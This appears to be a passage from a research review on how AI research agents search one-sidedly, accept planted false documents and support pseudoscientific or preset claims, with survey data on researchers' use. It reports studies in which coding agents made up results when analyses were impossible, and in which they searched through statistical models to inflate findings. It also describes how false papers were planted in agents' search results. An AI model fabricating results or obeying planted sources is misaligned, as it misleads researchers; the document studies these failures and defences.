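In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied similar instructions in a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2-4-6, and has to find the hidden rule they follow by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fits. Wason's rule was any three increasing numbers. A player who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8-10-12 will hear yes and learn little. Trying 1-2-3 would prove the guess wrong, because it gets a yes even though it breaks the guessed rule.

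Six of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right on their first announcement. They had made 1.79 tests that broke their own guess for every test that fitted it, compared with 0.24 among the other participants. Jhaveri and colleagues tested 11 versions of eight models on a larger set of rules, running three of the models both with and without a reasoning mode. Every version made more tests that fitted its guess than tests that broke it, with between 0.14 and 0.72 breaking tests for each fitting one. Versions with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

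The team then tried two techniques that help people. In the first, the player takes some property of the last triple and reverses it. In the second, the player looks for two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. Among the six versions that reason before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. Among the five that don't, it rose from 19% to 25% with the first technique and fell to 13% with the second. So a prompt that helps one kind of model can fail with another, as in Xiao and Yu's experiment.

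Performance also depended on more than confirmation bias. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, although its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that a test that fits the guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower. The game's rules were mostly broad, which makes such tests look less useful than they sometimes are.

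The game also differs from a literature review in that players can't select tests by their answers, so even a biased player can get an unwelcome one. Published studies already have results, so a query such as "green wards shorten recovery" can select papers by what they found, and the searcher may never receive the equivalent of a "no".

### The order of the search results

A search can become one-sided even if the user has expressed no opinion. In another of their experiments, Xiao and Yu fixed the first page of results to contain one document supporting the correct answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. They varied only which of the two relevant documents came first. The agent could use its tools three times.

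Putting the wrong document first made nine of the ten models detectably more likely to give the wrong answer, by between 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 and 66 for MiniMax. The tenth, Fable 5, had too many missing answers to judge. The user's mistaken belief had not harmed Claude Opus 5's answers, but putting the wrong document first made it 26 points more likely to give the wrong answer. In 142 trials it stopped without opening the correct document, and it gave the wrong answer in 43% of them. It never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened that document.

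The effect almost disappeared when Xiao and Yu put the full text of all the relevant documents into the prompt. Only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect, of 7.5 points. The models could generally weigh conflicting documents once they had them all, so much of the problem arises when the agent decides what to read. The two conditions are not perfectly comparable, because supplying every document also removes the limit on reading. Some models also declined to choose an answer in most trials. GLM-5 did so 89% of the time, which partly explains why it looks so resistant to the effect.

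Search engines often rank well-known papers highly. An agent that stops after a few results could therefore miss neglected contrary studies, such as those on β amyloid, even if it is not biased toward one side.

Earlier unsuccessful searches can make an agent less likely to change its approach. Xiao and Yu gave some agents a record of ten such searches. Qwen3-Next then changed its approach in only 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after an equally long record of neutral searches. The drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points for seven other models, and MiniMax showed no drop.

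### How early documents steer later searches

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, followed this process through longer searches. (The first author is a different Xiao.) An agent that happens to read a supportive document may write its next query in similar terms, open more documents like it, and stop once the answer seems clear. It has then read a biased sample, even if it describes each document accurately.

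The team tested this with Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, on 36 disputed claims. They replaced the agent's web search with a fixed set of documents, some supporting the claim and some undermining it. In each pair of runs, the agent started with the same query, but the search favoured supportive documents in one run and opposing documents in the other. By the fourth search, the agent's queries differed between the two runs in 63.9% of the pairs, and the sequence of documents it had received differed in 75.0%.

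Each document had a score between −1 (against the claim) and 1 (for it). After two searches, the average score of the documents read differed by 0.58 between the two runs of a pair, although both runs had the same documents available. In 49% of runs, this average fell in a different category (for, against or neutral) from the average for all available documents. The researchers built the unequal ranking into the search, so these numbers don't measure how biased an ordinary search engine is. The results show that the agent's queries changed, but not that the new queries favoured the side it had already seen.

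The evidence about stopping is weaker. In another 4,800 runs on questions from medical reviews, the team compared letting the agent choose documents with choosing them at random, and letting it decide when to stop with making it continue for ten rounds. When they repeated each comparison three times, the effect of the agent's choice of documents on a given question was fairly consistent (reliability of about 0.68, where 1 is perfect), but the effect of its stopping decision was barely consistent (about 0.10). Early stopping can leave out evidence, but in this experiment it did not shift the answer to a particular question in a predictable direction.

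### Correcting for what the agent did not read

Xiao and colleagues also propose a method, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), for estimating the balance of all the available documents from the few that an agent read. It resembles the way a pollster gives more weight to people who rarely answer the phone.

1. Before the search, predict the score of every available document from information such as its text, and average the predictions.
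2. For each document the agent reads, subtract the predicted score from the actual one.
3. Divide this difference by the chance that the agent would pick that document at that point, and by the chance that the search would last that long. A document that the agent was unlikely to reach therefore counts for more.
4. Average these weighted differences, and add part of the result to the prediction from the first step.

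As a formula, this is

estimate = m̄ + λ · (1/K) · Σ (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N · pₜ · sₜ)

where m̄ is the average prediction, N is the number of available documents and K is the maximum number of rounds. For the document read in round t, Yₜ is the actual score, mₜ the predicted score, pₜ the chance of picking it and sₜ the chance of reaching that round. λ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of the correction to keep. Any result outside the range from −1 to 1 is cut back to the nearest limit.

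The 20 imaginary ward studies show why this works. If the 8 favourable studies each score 1 and the 12 unfavourable ones each score −1, the true average is −0.2. If the agent is three times as likely to pick any given favourable study as any given unfavourable one, its chance of picking a particular study is 3/36 if the study is favourable and 1/36 if it is unfavourable. Two thirds of the studies it reads will then be favourable, and their plain average will be about +0.33, which has the wrong sign.

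If the prediction is 0 for every study and the whole correction is kept, each favourable study counts as 1 ÷ (20 × 3/36) = 0.6, and each unfavourable one as −1 ÷ (20 × 1/36) = −1.8. Averaged over many searches, the expected result is 2/3 × 0.6 − 1/3 × 1.8 = −0.2, which is the true average. But about one search in eight would find five favourable studies in a row, and its corrected estimate would be +0.6. CESS therefore keeps only part of the correction, about half in most of the tests, and relies on the prediction for the rest.

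Xiao and colleagues tested CESS on 200 questions from medical systematic reviews, covering 3,169 studies. Compared with a plain average of the studies read, CESS reduced the average error by 9.2%, from 0.174 to 0.158, and the difference caused by reordering the studies by 39.4%. With the public agent and two searches per question, the error fell by 60.1%, from 0.573 to 0.229, and the effect of reordering fell by 87.2%.

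Most of the larger improvement seems to come from the prediction rather than the weighting. For the public agent, the prediction alone had an error of 0.240, almost as low as the full method's, without using anything the agent had read. In longer searches of up to ten rounds, simple shrinkage, which moves the plain average towards the typical answer to other questions, had an error of 0.243, compared with 0.310 for CESS. CESS was less sensitive to the order of the documents, however. At equal accuracy, it was less sensitive to order than simple shrinkage in 10 of 28 comparisons, and the other 18 showed no detectable difference.

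The method's requirements are a bigger obstacle than its accuracy. Someone has to list all the relevant documents in advance and record the agent's chance of picking each one at every step. The team could do this because they had built the search tool. Commercial search engines don't publish these probabilities, and a researcher who already had a complete list of the relevant studies could read them instead.

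Every document must also have some chance of being picked. A simulated agent that always chose the same document in the same situation could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average. When documents are out of reach, CESS gives a range instead of a single estimate, and here that range would cover nearly the whole scale from −1 to 1. It would correctly reflect the uncertainty, but the reader would learn almost nothing about the hypothesis from it.

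Even a perfect correction would recover only the balance of the listed documents. The tests gave every study equal weight, and the medical scores recorded the direction of a result but not its size. If journals had rejected the studies that found no effect, CESS would reproduce the bias of the published literature.

### Searching in several directions at once

It may be easier to prevent a one-sided search than to correct one. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined where deep research agents go wrong. On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, about 78% of failed searches went wrong when the agent chose what to look for. Agents that investigated specific candidates but rarely switched between them succeeded only 25% of the time.

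The HypoSearch system first asks the model for up to five possible answers or lines of inquiry. It then runs a separate search for each, with instructions to record support, contradictions and remaining doubts. No search has access to the others, so an early find in one cannot crowd out the rest. Finally, the model compares the evidence from all of them and either answers or starts another round.

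On a small version of BrowseComp, HypoSearch raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7% to 60.0%. But running five ordinary searches and keeping the most confident answer reached 58.3%, so the separate hypotheses added only 1.7 points. The advantage on other tests was also small, though HypoSearch used about 30% fewer searches and page visits than five full runs. On ResearchRubrics, the test closest to writing a literature review, it beat the best of five runs by 0.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

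Zhou and colleagues did not test whether HypoSearch finds a fairer share of the evidence on a disputed claim. Most of their questions have one correct answer, which an agent can recognise when it finds it, but searches on a disputed hypothesis might all return plausible support. The hypotheses also come from a single model, so the system cannot explore a possibility that the model doesn't generate. With only two or three hypotheses, HypoSearch sometimes did worse than a vote among ordinary searches.

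Searching separately for and against a claim has some theoretical support. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes an economic model of a trial in which the jury wrongly treats the evidence it sees as a random sample. If both parties produce evidence, the jury still reaches the decision it would have made with full information. This result depends on assumptions about the two parties that a single agent would probably not meet if it made little effort to find evidence for the other side.

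*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) addresses a later problem, in which an agent reads evidence but ignores it. Its proposed protocol requires the agent to state how strongly it believes each hypothesis and to link every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. An agent that only planned its work never recorded such a change. The protocol makes ignored evidence easier to spot, but an agent could still give evidence the wrong weight. Ríos-García and colleagues are sceptical of such additions in general. In their tests, the choice between two software frameworks accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, while the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%.

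### From invented documents to real literature

Xiao and Yu used collections of 19 to 29 documents with a median length of 17 or 18 words. Researchers can identify exactly what an agent missed in collections this small, but a real literature review differs in ways that could make the bias smaller or larger.

A deep research agent should find counter-evidence more easily, because it can run dozens of searches, far more than eight. Modern search tools match meaning as well as keywords, so a query with the wrong name or outcome might still return contrary work. Real papers also discuss and cite studies they disagree with, so an agent can find those studies that way too.

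On the other hand, the invented questions had a correct answer, and the first-hand records that supported it made up half of the relevant documents. A real hypothesis may have no settled answer, the contrary studies may be few and rarely cited, and their authors may have used different terms. The agent may also have learned the popular view in training. The user's belief is likely to be stronger, too. The users in the experiment said they were unsure and asked the agent to check, but a researcher may ask for papers that support a claim.

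The tests on real documents suggest that the effect of document order depends on the subject. Reordering the documents changed the average less in the medical reviews than in the disputed claims, although the agents also read more documents per medical question. Many studies of a medical treatment report similar or inconclusive results, so it matters less which ones an agent reads. The first few documents matter much more when a claim has two clearly opposed sides.

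Commercial products give one-sided answers to real users' questions. *DeepTRACE* (2025) put debate questions to several deep research systems. GPT-5 gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of the questions, YouChat to 63.1% and Copilot to 94.8%. These systems are more than a year old. A one-sided answer may also have different causes: a one-sided search, ignoring one side of what the search found, or evidence that is itself lopsided. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared five search systems on 11,000 real queries. The systems chose very different sources for the same query, and the bias in their choice grew when they wrote the answer. Most of the queries asked for ordinary facts, so the study provides little evidence about scientific disputes.

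None of these experiments tested an agent on a real scientific question, with and without a user's stated opinion, and compared the papers it found with those in a thorough systematic review. Such a test would measure one-sided selection directly, but it would have to use reviews published after the models were trained, so that the lists of studies were not in the training data.

*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) found that deep research tools given the same request several times produced a markedly different report each time. Combining several runs roughly doubled the number of papers found. But if a researcher asks every time for evidence that, for example, green hospital wards shorten recovery, the additional papers may mostly support that claim. The researcher would learn more by also asking, in a separate session, for evidence that ward colour makes no difference.

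## Experiments that give research agents a false claim or a false source

Even an agent that searches fairly can produce false support for a hypothesis if the user has fixed the conclusion in advance or if one of the sources is false. In experiments, some researchers gave an agent a false claim and asked for a paper supporting it, while others asked an ordinary question and planted a false document among the search results.

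### Papers in support of absurd claims

*PseudoBench* (2026) tested seven research agents on 200 pseudoscientific claims. One task was to invent a perpetual motion machine. The team collected 8,484 items from Wikipedia and from a Chinese forum for fringe theories, then removed duplicates and anything scientists might seriously debate. The remaining items were either impossible to test or contrary to well-established science.

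Each agent received a claim and a few sentences of supposed evidence. It had to plan a study, write code, produce results and deliver a finished paper. The prompt's instructions were to prefer material and methods "more favorable to supporting the proposition" and not to turn the task into "an external truth-checking exercise".

GPT-5.4 then rated each paper from 1 to 5 on 14 criteria in three groups: quality (how much it resembles a proper paper), alignment (how faithfully it keeps the claim and its evidence) and persuasiveness (how likely it is to mislead a non-expert). The resistance score comes from these ratings:

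group score = 25 × (average rating − 1)

resistance = 100 − (quality + alignment + persuasiveness) / 3

| Agent | Quality | Alignment | Persuasiveness | Resistance | Papers that dropped or refuted the claim | Minutes per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84.8 | 70.9 | 62.0 | 27.4 | 13.4% | 4.7 |
| EvoScientist | 86.4 | 67.2 | 65.8 | 26.9 | 3.5% | 8.4 |
| Nanobot | 80.4 | 80.7 | 74.5 | 21.5 | 4.0% | 3.5 |
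| ResearchClaw | 81.8 | 81.4 | 76.0 | 20.3 | 1.5% | 4.3 |
| Codex | 90.0 | 77.6 | 74.2 | 19.4 | 7.0% | 13.9 |
| ARIS | 82.0 | 84.8 | 77.6 | 18.6 | 2.0% | 4.1 |
| Claude Code | 89.3 | 83.4 | 81.2 | 15.4 | 4.2% | 10.1 |

Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and the other six ran on GPT-5.4. Claude Code refused 4% of the tasks outright, OpenClaw refused 3%, and the others refused none.

The resistance score is a poor measure because good writing lowers it. A shoddy paper that fully supported its claim, with 40 for quality, 100 for alignment and 70 for persuasiveness, would score 30, higher than any of the seven agents scored. A flawless paper that refuted the claim could score at most about 67. The share of papers that dropped or refuted the claim is easier to interpret, and it was also low.

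The papers best preserved claims that resembled ordinary science. On a scale from 0 to 100 for preservation, claims in physics, engineering and earth science averaged about 86 to 87, compared with 74 to 75 for mathematics and mysticism. The team's untested explanation is that an agent can check a mathematical claim by calculation, whereas physics has many formulas and models to build on but often no quick way to refute the result. If this is right, an agent would find it harder to reject a researcher's plausible mistake than any claim in the test.

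Most of the references in the papers were also genuine. GPT-5.4 flagged between 3.9% and 18.0% of the outside references as suspected fabrications, depending on the agent. A paper on perpetual motion would still cite real physics after those references were deleted.

### How much depends on the instructions

The prompts behind PseudoBench's main results forbid the agent to check the claim, which an honest researcher would be unlikely to do. An agent that obeys may only be following instructions, so these results measure compliance more than belief in the claim.

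The team partly addressed this objection by giving Codex all 200 claims again, without the instructions to favour the claim and avoid checking it. The papers were almost as polished as before, but alignment fell from 77.6 to 42.5 and persuasiveness from 74.2 to 19.7. The share of papers that dropped or refuted the claim rose from 7.0% to 48.5%.

The team counts the other 51.5% as supporting pseudoscience, which is probably too many, since some of those papers may have weakened the claim considerably without abandoning it. The new prompt also may not have been fully neutral. The team's list of changes doesn't mention the task description, which asks for methods that support the claim, so that part seems to have stayed. A researcher who asks an agent to investigate a pet theory therefore has a better chance of learning that it is wrong than the main scores suggest, at least if the theory is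 absurd.

A request that an honest researcher could easily write can also bias an agent. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) describes a test in which two coding agents analysed four political science datasets that had shown little or no effect. The agents refused direct requests for a significant result as scientific misconduct. But when the prompt described trying many statistical models as a way to report uncertainty, they searched through the models and produced inflated results.

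In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code and Codex reran published analyses with prompts that nudged them towards confirming the original results. Their overall accuracy did not fall, and Codex's rose from 62.1% to 74.1%. However, when an analysis was impossible to complete, both agents abandoned their correct assessment that it was impossible and made up plausible results, filling the gaps with numbers from the published paper. A reader would mistake such a result for independent confirmation of that paper.

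Agents seem to do better when they can test a mistaken idea against their own data. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 simulate a light detector buried in ice and look for a measurement that distinguishes muons from electrons. Five of the agents received background notes falsely stating that electrons produce a larger share of their light in the first moments than muons do. In the simulations, the share was roughly twice as large for muons at the two shorter distances, and all five agents rejected the statement.

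One of the five then chose a different measurement and defended it with claims that its own tables contradicted. It attributed a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds to the geometry of the muon's path, when its own data showed a total spread of 6.7 nanoseconds. Three of five agents given no hints made a similar mistake. These are small numbers from one physics problem. The results suggest that an agent may correct a researcher's mistaken idea if the idea is easy to test, but that the researcher should still check the agent's alternative explanation.

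### Explanations written after the result

A researcher may also have a real result and want a theory to explain it. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, automated this step. They first searched 31,460 signals calculated from company accounts, such as the ratio of current assets to earnings, for ones that predicted stock returns. After they removed duplicates and signals with too little data, 17,074 remained, and 96 of these passed a series of increasingly strict tests.

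Language models supplied the theory only afterwards. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave each signal a respectable name, such as "Operating Liquidity Margin". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the text, including about 300 words of "hypothesis development" that proposed economic reasons for the pattern and cited earlier studies. The data work took about a day of computing, and the writing took minutes. The process produced three complete papers for each signal, each with a different theory, for a total of 288 papers. Most references to well-known papers were accurate, but the model sometimes invented more specific or recent ones.

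Presenting an after-the-fact hypothesis as if it had come first is known as HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known. The ward example shows why it misleads. Suppose a hospital compares green and white rooms in 20 separate groups of patients, and colour has no effect in any of them. The chance that at least one comparison passes the usual 5% test for statistical significance is

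1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If the women over 60 happen to go home earlier, a model can write an explanation, with references, of why older women should respond to green. It could write an equally fluent explanation for men under 40. A reader who thinks the explanation came before the result will believe that luck had only a 5% chance of producing that result. The explanation adds no evidence, because the model would have written one for whichever group stood out.

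The finance papers illustrate this well because they explain the same pattern with several theories. *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (Novy-Marx and Velikov, 2026) used 95 signals in the version published in the *Journal of Economic Literature*. According to a summary on Velikov's website, each signal had four papers, one for each of three economic theories and a fourth left unrestricted. In one theory, investors are slow to absorb information, so the pattern should fade as they catch on. In another, the extra return is a reward for risk, so it should last. The existing data fit both papers equally well.

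Novy-Marx and Velikov's project was a demonstration, not a controlled experiment. They did not test whether the model would also explain made-up patterns, or whether readers found the papers convincing. They point out that theorising after an observation is normal in science. Newton is said to have thought of gravity after seeing an apple fall, but his theory went on to predict the motions of planets and tides. They recommend judging an economic explanation partly by the new predictions it makes.

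The problem predates AI. Novy-Marx and Velikov cite research by Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, who compared stock-market predictors from peer-reviewed papers with predictors found by blind data mining. Both sets of predictors kept only about half their predictive power in new data, so the theories in the published papers seem to have added little, although human economists wrote them and referees approved them. A researcher can use a language model to produce such theories in minutes and choose the most convincing.

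An honest researcher could do this without noticing. Someone who finds an unexpected pattern and asks a model what might explain it will get a sensible answer with citations, and may later remember that explanation as their reason for looking for the pattern. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers who run cheap AI experiments should record their hypotheses beforehand, disclose how many versions they tried and label exploratory work as exploratory.

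*Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes a way to correct reported statistics when an agent chose the analysis. The method first reruns the agent on random parts of the data to estimate how strongly the agent's choice of analysis depends on getting a favourable result. It would miss any selection by the researcher, such as running the agent ten times and keeping one answer.

### Planting a false document

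A user with no opinion can still get a false conclusion from an agent that trusts a bad source. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) built MisKnow-Agent, a system that writes false documents for particular research questions. They used 100 tasks from a public benchmark and invented one false conclusion for each. For example, one task is to work out how to model an electric field around a catalyst when its orientation is uncertain. The false documents present a nonexistent setting in a chemistry program as a new feature that solves the problem automatically, improves accuracy by at least 17.3% and is already used by 92% of research groups in the field.

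The system wrote each document in one of four styles and attributed it to an invented institution of high, medium or low authority. There were five institutions at each level, which made 60 documents per task. Of the 6,000 documents, 5,933 passed quality checks. The team also confirmed by hand that all 100 conclusions were false.

They then added the documents to the search results of two open-source deep research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three different models. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion. Adding one false document raised the share of reports that did so from 0% to 54.7%.

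| False documents available | Six open-source combinations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| One paper, high authority | 54.7% | 27% |
| Three papers, high authority | 61.0% | 54% |
| Three papers, medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Three papers, low authority | 46.2% | 8% |
| Three blog articles, high authority | 53.0% | 41% |
| Three news articles, high authority | 44.0% | 34% |
| Three social media posts, high authority | 37.5% | 28% |

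The system wrote all the documents to the same standard, so the authority levels differed only in the publisher's name and web address. Gemini still adopted the conclusion almost seven times as often from a prestigious source as from an obscure one. Gemini's figures are not fully comparable with the others because Zhu and colleagues could not alter its web search and supplied the documents as local files instead.

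The timing of the false documents had the largest effect. The share of reports that adopted the conclusion was 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search results and 85.5% when they appeared in the last results before writing. An agent that finds a false document early may later find better material that displaces it, but the agents did not reliably reject false documents at any stage.

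The documents' position in the results hardly mattered (66.2% at the top, 64.5% at the bottom). Xiao and Yu found a strong effect of order, but Zhu and colleagues' agents could read much more than theirs.

The 54.7% figure applies when somebody has published a false answer to exactly the question the user asks, in a form that search engines find easily, so it does not estimate how often ordinary reports are wrong. With three such documents available, the open-source agents retrieved at least one in 72% to 98% of tasks, depending on the combination. The team did not test people, who might believe a well-written paper from a famous institution about as often as the agents did.

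Real literatures contain bad sources, including false papers published in journals. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. The paper also points out that retracted papers are rare overall but concentrated in disputed and fraud-prone subjects, where a researcher with a mistaken hypothesis is more likely to come across them.

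A researcher with a mistaken hypothesis would probably fare worse than the neutral users in Zhu and colleagues' test. Xiao and Yu found that some agents put the user's suggested answer into their search queries, which would make a false document supporting that answer easier to find. The researcher would then see the hypothesis confirmed by what looks like an independent source.

### Why one document can be enough

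Before the experiment, five models with web search examined each false document, and the team kept only those that all five classified as misleading. The five included all three models that ran the open-source agents. Yet when an agent retrieved at least one false document during a task, it adopted the false conclusion between 51% and 81% of the time. The models could detect the falsehood when this was their only task, but often didn't when they were writing a report. The screening removed false documents that the models could not recognise, which would presumably do more damage.

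A false claim about a made-up software setting is also hard to catch because no one writes papers to say that the setting doesn't exist, so the agent has to notice that no other source mentions it. A false claim about a well-studied treatment might be easier to catch because real trials would contradict it.

Models may also give a single piece of evidence too much weight. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gave models real biological hypotheses with up to 16 related experimental results, one at a time, and asked after each result how likely the hypothesis was to be true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones more often than chance. But they changed their estimates too much after each result, and their probabilities were no more accurate than answering 50% every time. All the results were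 genuine, so the test only suggests why one false document might sway a report.

### Warnings and second checks

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow, which had adopted between 60% and 76% of the false conclusions, depending on the model. In one, a prompt told the agent to treat information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it. This reduced adoption to between 37% and 57%. In the other, a second agent checked the finished report claim by claim, which reduced adoption to between 20% and 58%.

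Using both defences gave the best result for two of the three models, with adoption as low as 15%. For the third, Intern-S1-Pro, adoption was 62%, slightly higher than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the false documents again and accept them as confirmation.

No one appears to have repeated PseudoBench or MisKnow-Agent on the flagship models of late 2026. The nearest substitute is a study of shopping questions, *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It gave ten agents 120 product questions and a collection of about 72,000 real web pages, plus 770 pages promoting invented brands. Some of the false pages only asserted a claim, while others supported the same claim with ratings, certificates and test reports. The table covers the two proprietary models and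 the open model that did best with a warning, and shows how often each recommended an invented brand after seeing it.

| Model | Bare assertion | Bare assertion, with warning | Apparent evidence | Apparent evidence, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 17.2% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 33.3% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 10.9% | 35.9% | 18.8% |

The warning helped Kimi K3 a lot and GPT-5.6 Sol very little. Across all ten models, it raised the share of cases in which the agent obtained independent evidence about the brand from about 2% to 17%. The agents checked elaborate pages as often as simple ones, but recommended the brands on elaborate pages more often (38.6% against 28.6%). Bi and colleagues counted even weak endorsements such as "worth considering", which would matter less in a scientific report. But the tables and references in a false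 paper also appear to corroborate its claims, so their result may well apply to science.

Labelling a source as unchecked may not help either. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for an item's colour code when the only available record listed the wrong one. The model could decline to choose. It gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials with an unlabelled record, and in 15 of 24 when the record was labelled as unchecked and included other added details. When the unlabelled version was repeated four days later, the model gave the wrong code in 7 of 24 trials, so the exact rates are unstable. The model also had no other information, so the recorded code was a reasonable guess.

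In a separate run, Bronder let the model look up the code in an independent source. The model did so in all 96 trials and never gave the wrong code. However, that source was always right, and the set-up encouraged the model to use it. An agent checking a disputed hypothesis usually has to go back to the same literature that contains the false paper.

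## Studies of how researchers use and check AI literature tools

A researcher who opens the sources can catch an invented reference, a miscitation or a false paper before it reaches a manuscript. Surveys suggest that most researchers now use AI and that most of these users check at least some of its output. Much less is known about how well they check, because few studies have involved observing researchers at work, and the participants in the large experiments on how people search were members of the public.

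### How many researchers use AI to find papers

Survey estimates of the share of researchers who use AI range from 10% to 84%, mainly because the questions differ. The highest figures include any use at all. Digital Scholarship's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025) summarises the publisher Wiley's survey of more than 2,400 researchers, in which use rose from 57% in 2024 to 84% in 2025. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the 1,260 social scientists Anthropic surveyed in early 2026 had tried a chatbot in their research.

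Fewer researchers use AI as a search tool. KPI Library's *Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Researchers from Springer Nature* describes a 2025 survey of 3,825 researchers, about 23% of whom used AI tools to search for scientific content, mostly alongside databases and ordinary search engines. In a survey of 11,500 researchers by the company Kudos, one in ten began their searches in an AI tool and a quarter began in a general search engine. Search engines increasingly show AI-written summaries, but 40% of the researchers Kudos surveyed thought humans had written or curated them, according to Research Information's *AI now mediates a third of scholarly information discovery, study finds*. Surveys may therefore understate AI's role in search, because some researchers use it without knowing.

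In a March 2026 Springer Nature survey with 10,480 responses, nearly half of the respondents often used AI to gather information and edit text. *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) puts the share at about 48% among researchers with less than three years' experience and 34% among those with 20 years or more. Less experienced researchers usually know their literature less well, so they may find it harder to notice a missing or misdescribed study. About 76% of the tools that respondents named were general-purpose models, not products built for literature searches.

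### Where the hypothesis comes from

Researchers tend to say that they keep the creative work for themselves, as they did in a 2025 survey of 3,200 researchers by the publisher Elsevier, according to Cursor's *Elsevier reports*. In the survey, 61% used AI to find recent research and 51% used it to collect and summarise literature. These percentages probably refer only to AI users, since just 58% of the whole sample used AI.

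Records of what scientists type into ChatGPT suggest that AI often has a part in the creative work too. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. During the study period, 68% of them sent at least three messages about exploring or refining research ideas. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, breaks these messages down:

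| What the scientist asked for | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| Improvement of an idea the scientist already had | 36% |
| Help with a specific question the scientist supplied | 35% |
| A research question proposed by ChatGPT | 23% |
| Unclassified | 6% |

So the scientist supplied the idea or question in about 71% of these messages. Xiao and Yu found that some agents searched one-sidedly in a similar situation, although a question does not always express a belief.

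These scientists had signed up for the plan, so they were probably keener on AI than most. To protect their privacy, software sorted the messages and nobody read them, so the team could not check the categories by hand. Two of the three researchers work for OpenAI, and Liao is a paid contractor there. Liao says nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers, according to 许's *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (2026).

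### Time saved and relevant papers found

Researchers report large benefits. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. In a survey, 251 of the scientists in the OpenAI study estimated that work of the same quality would take about 1.9 times as long without AI, and developing ideas about twice as long.

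All these figures are the scientists' own estimates. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature* that people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity. Codreanu and colleagues recruited their sample through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Google and OpenAI also sell the products that the two studies examined. The time savings may well be real, but measuring their size would require a controlled comparison.

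Claude found relevant papers that PubMed missed, which is some direct evidence that AI can improve literature searches. A researcher who used both would have seen more of the evidence than one who used PubMed alone. In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, most scientists also said that AI gave them better access to ideas from other disciplines. This could reduce one-sided selection if the contrary studies come from a neighbouring field and use different terms.

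Checking AI output takes up part of the time it saves. Of the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. In the OpenAI survey, the difficulty named most often was the time needed to check and correct answers (45%).

Scientists also have more ideas than they can test. In Codreanu and colleagues' survey, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu suspects that many of these hypotheses are worth considering, but told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that the study did not examine their quality. A laboratory with a long backlog has to choose what to test, and it is more likely to choose a hypothesis that comes with an impressive literature review, even if the AI tool selected the papers to fit the hypothesis.

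### What researchers mean by checking

The company Research Solutions surveyed more than 400 professionals, including academics and people in companies and healthcare. Of these, 52% said they always verified AI output and another 31% said they verified most of it, according to Library Learning Space (2026). "Verify" can mean anything from reading the answer for obvious mistakes to reading every cited paper, so these figures don't measure how many miscitations the respondents would catch.

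Researchers give less reassuring answers when asked more specific questions. Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers alongside their audit of conference papers. Of the 75 who used AI, 13 (17%) said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of 94 authors, 39 (41%) said they copied ready-made reference entries into their bibliographies without checking them, which would let through errors from any source. The samples are small (the 17% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points), and people may be reluctant to admit to careless citing.

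Peer reviewers offer limited protection against fake references. In the same survey, 23 of 30 reviewers did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. More than a quarter of the scientists in the OpenAI study used ChatGPT to review manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this.

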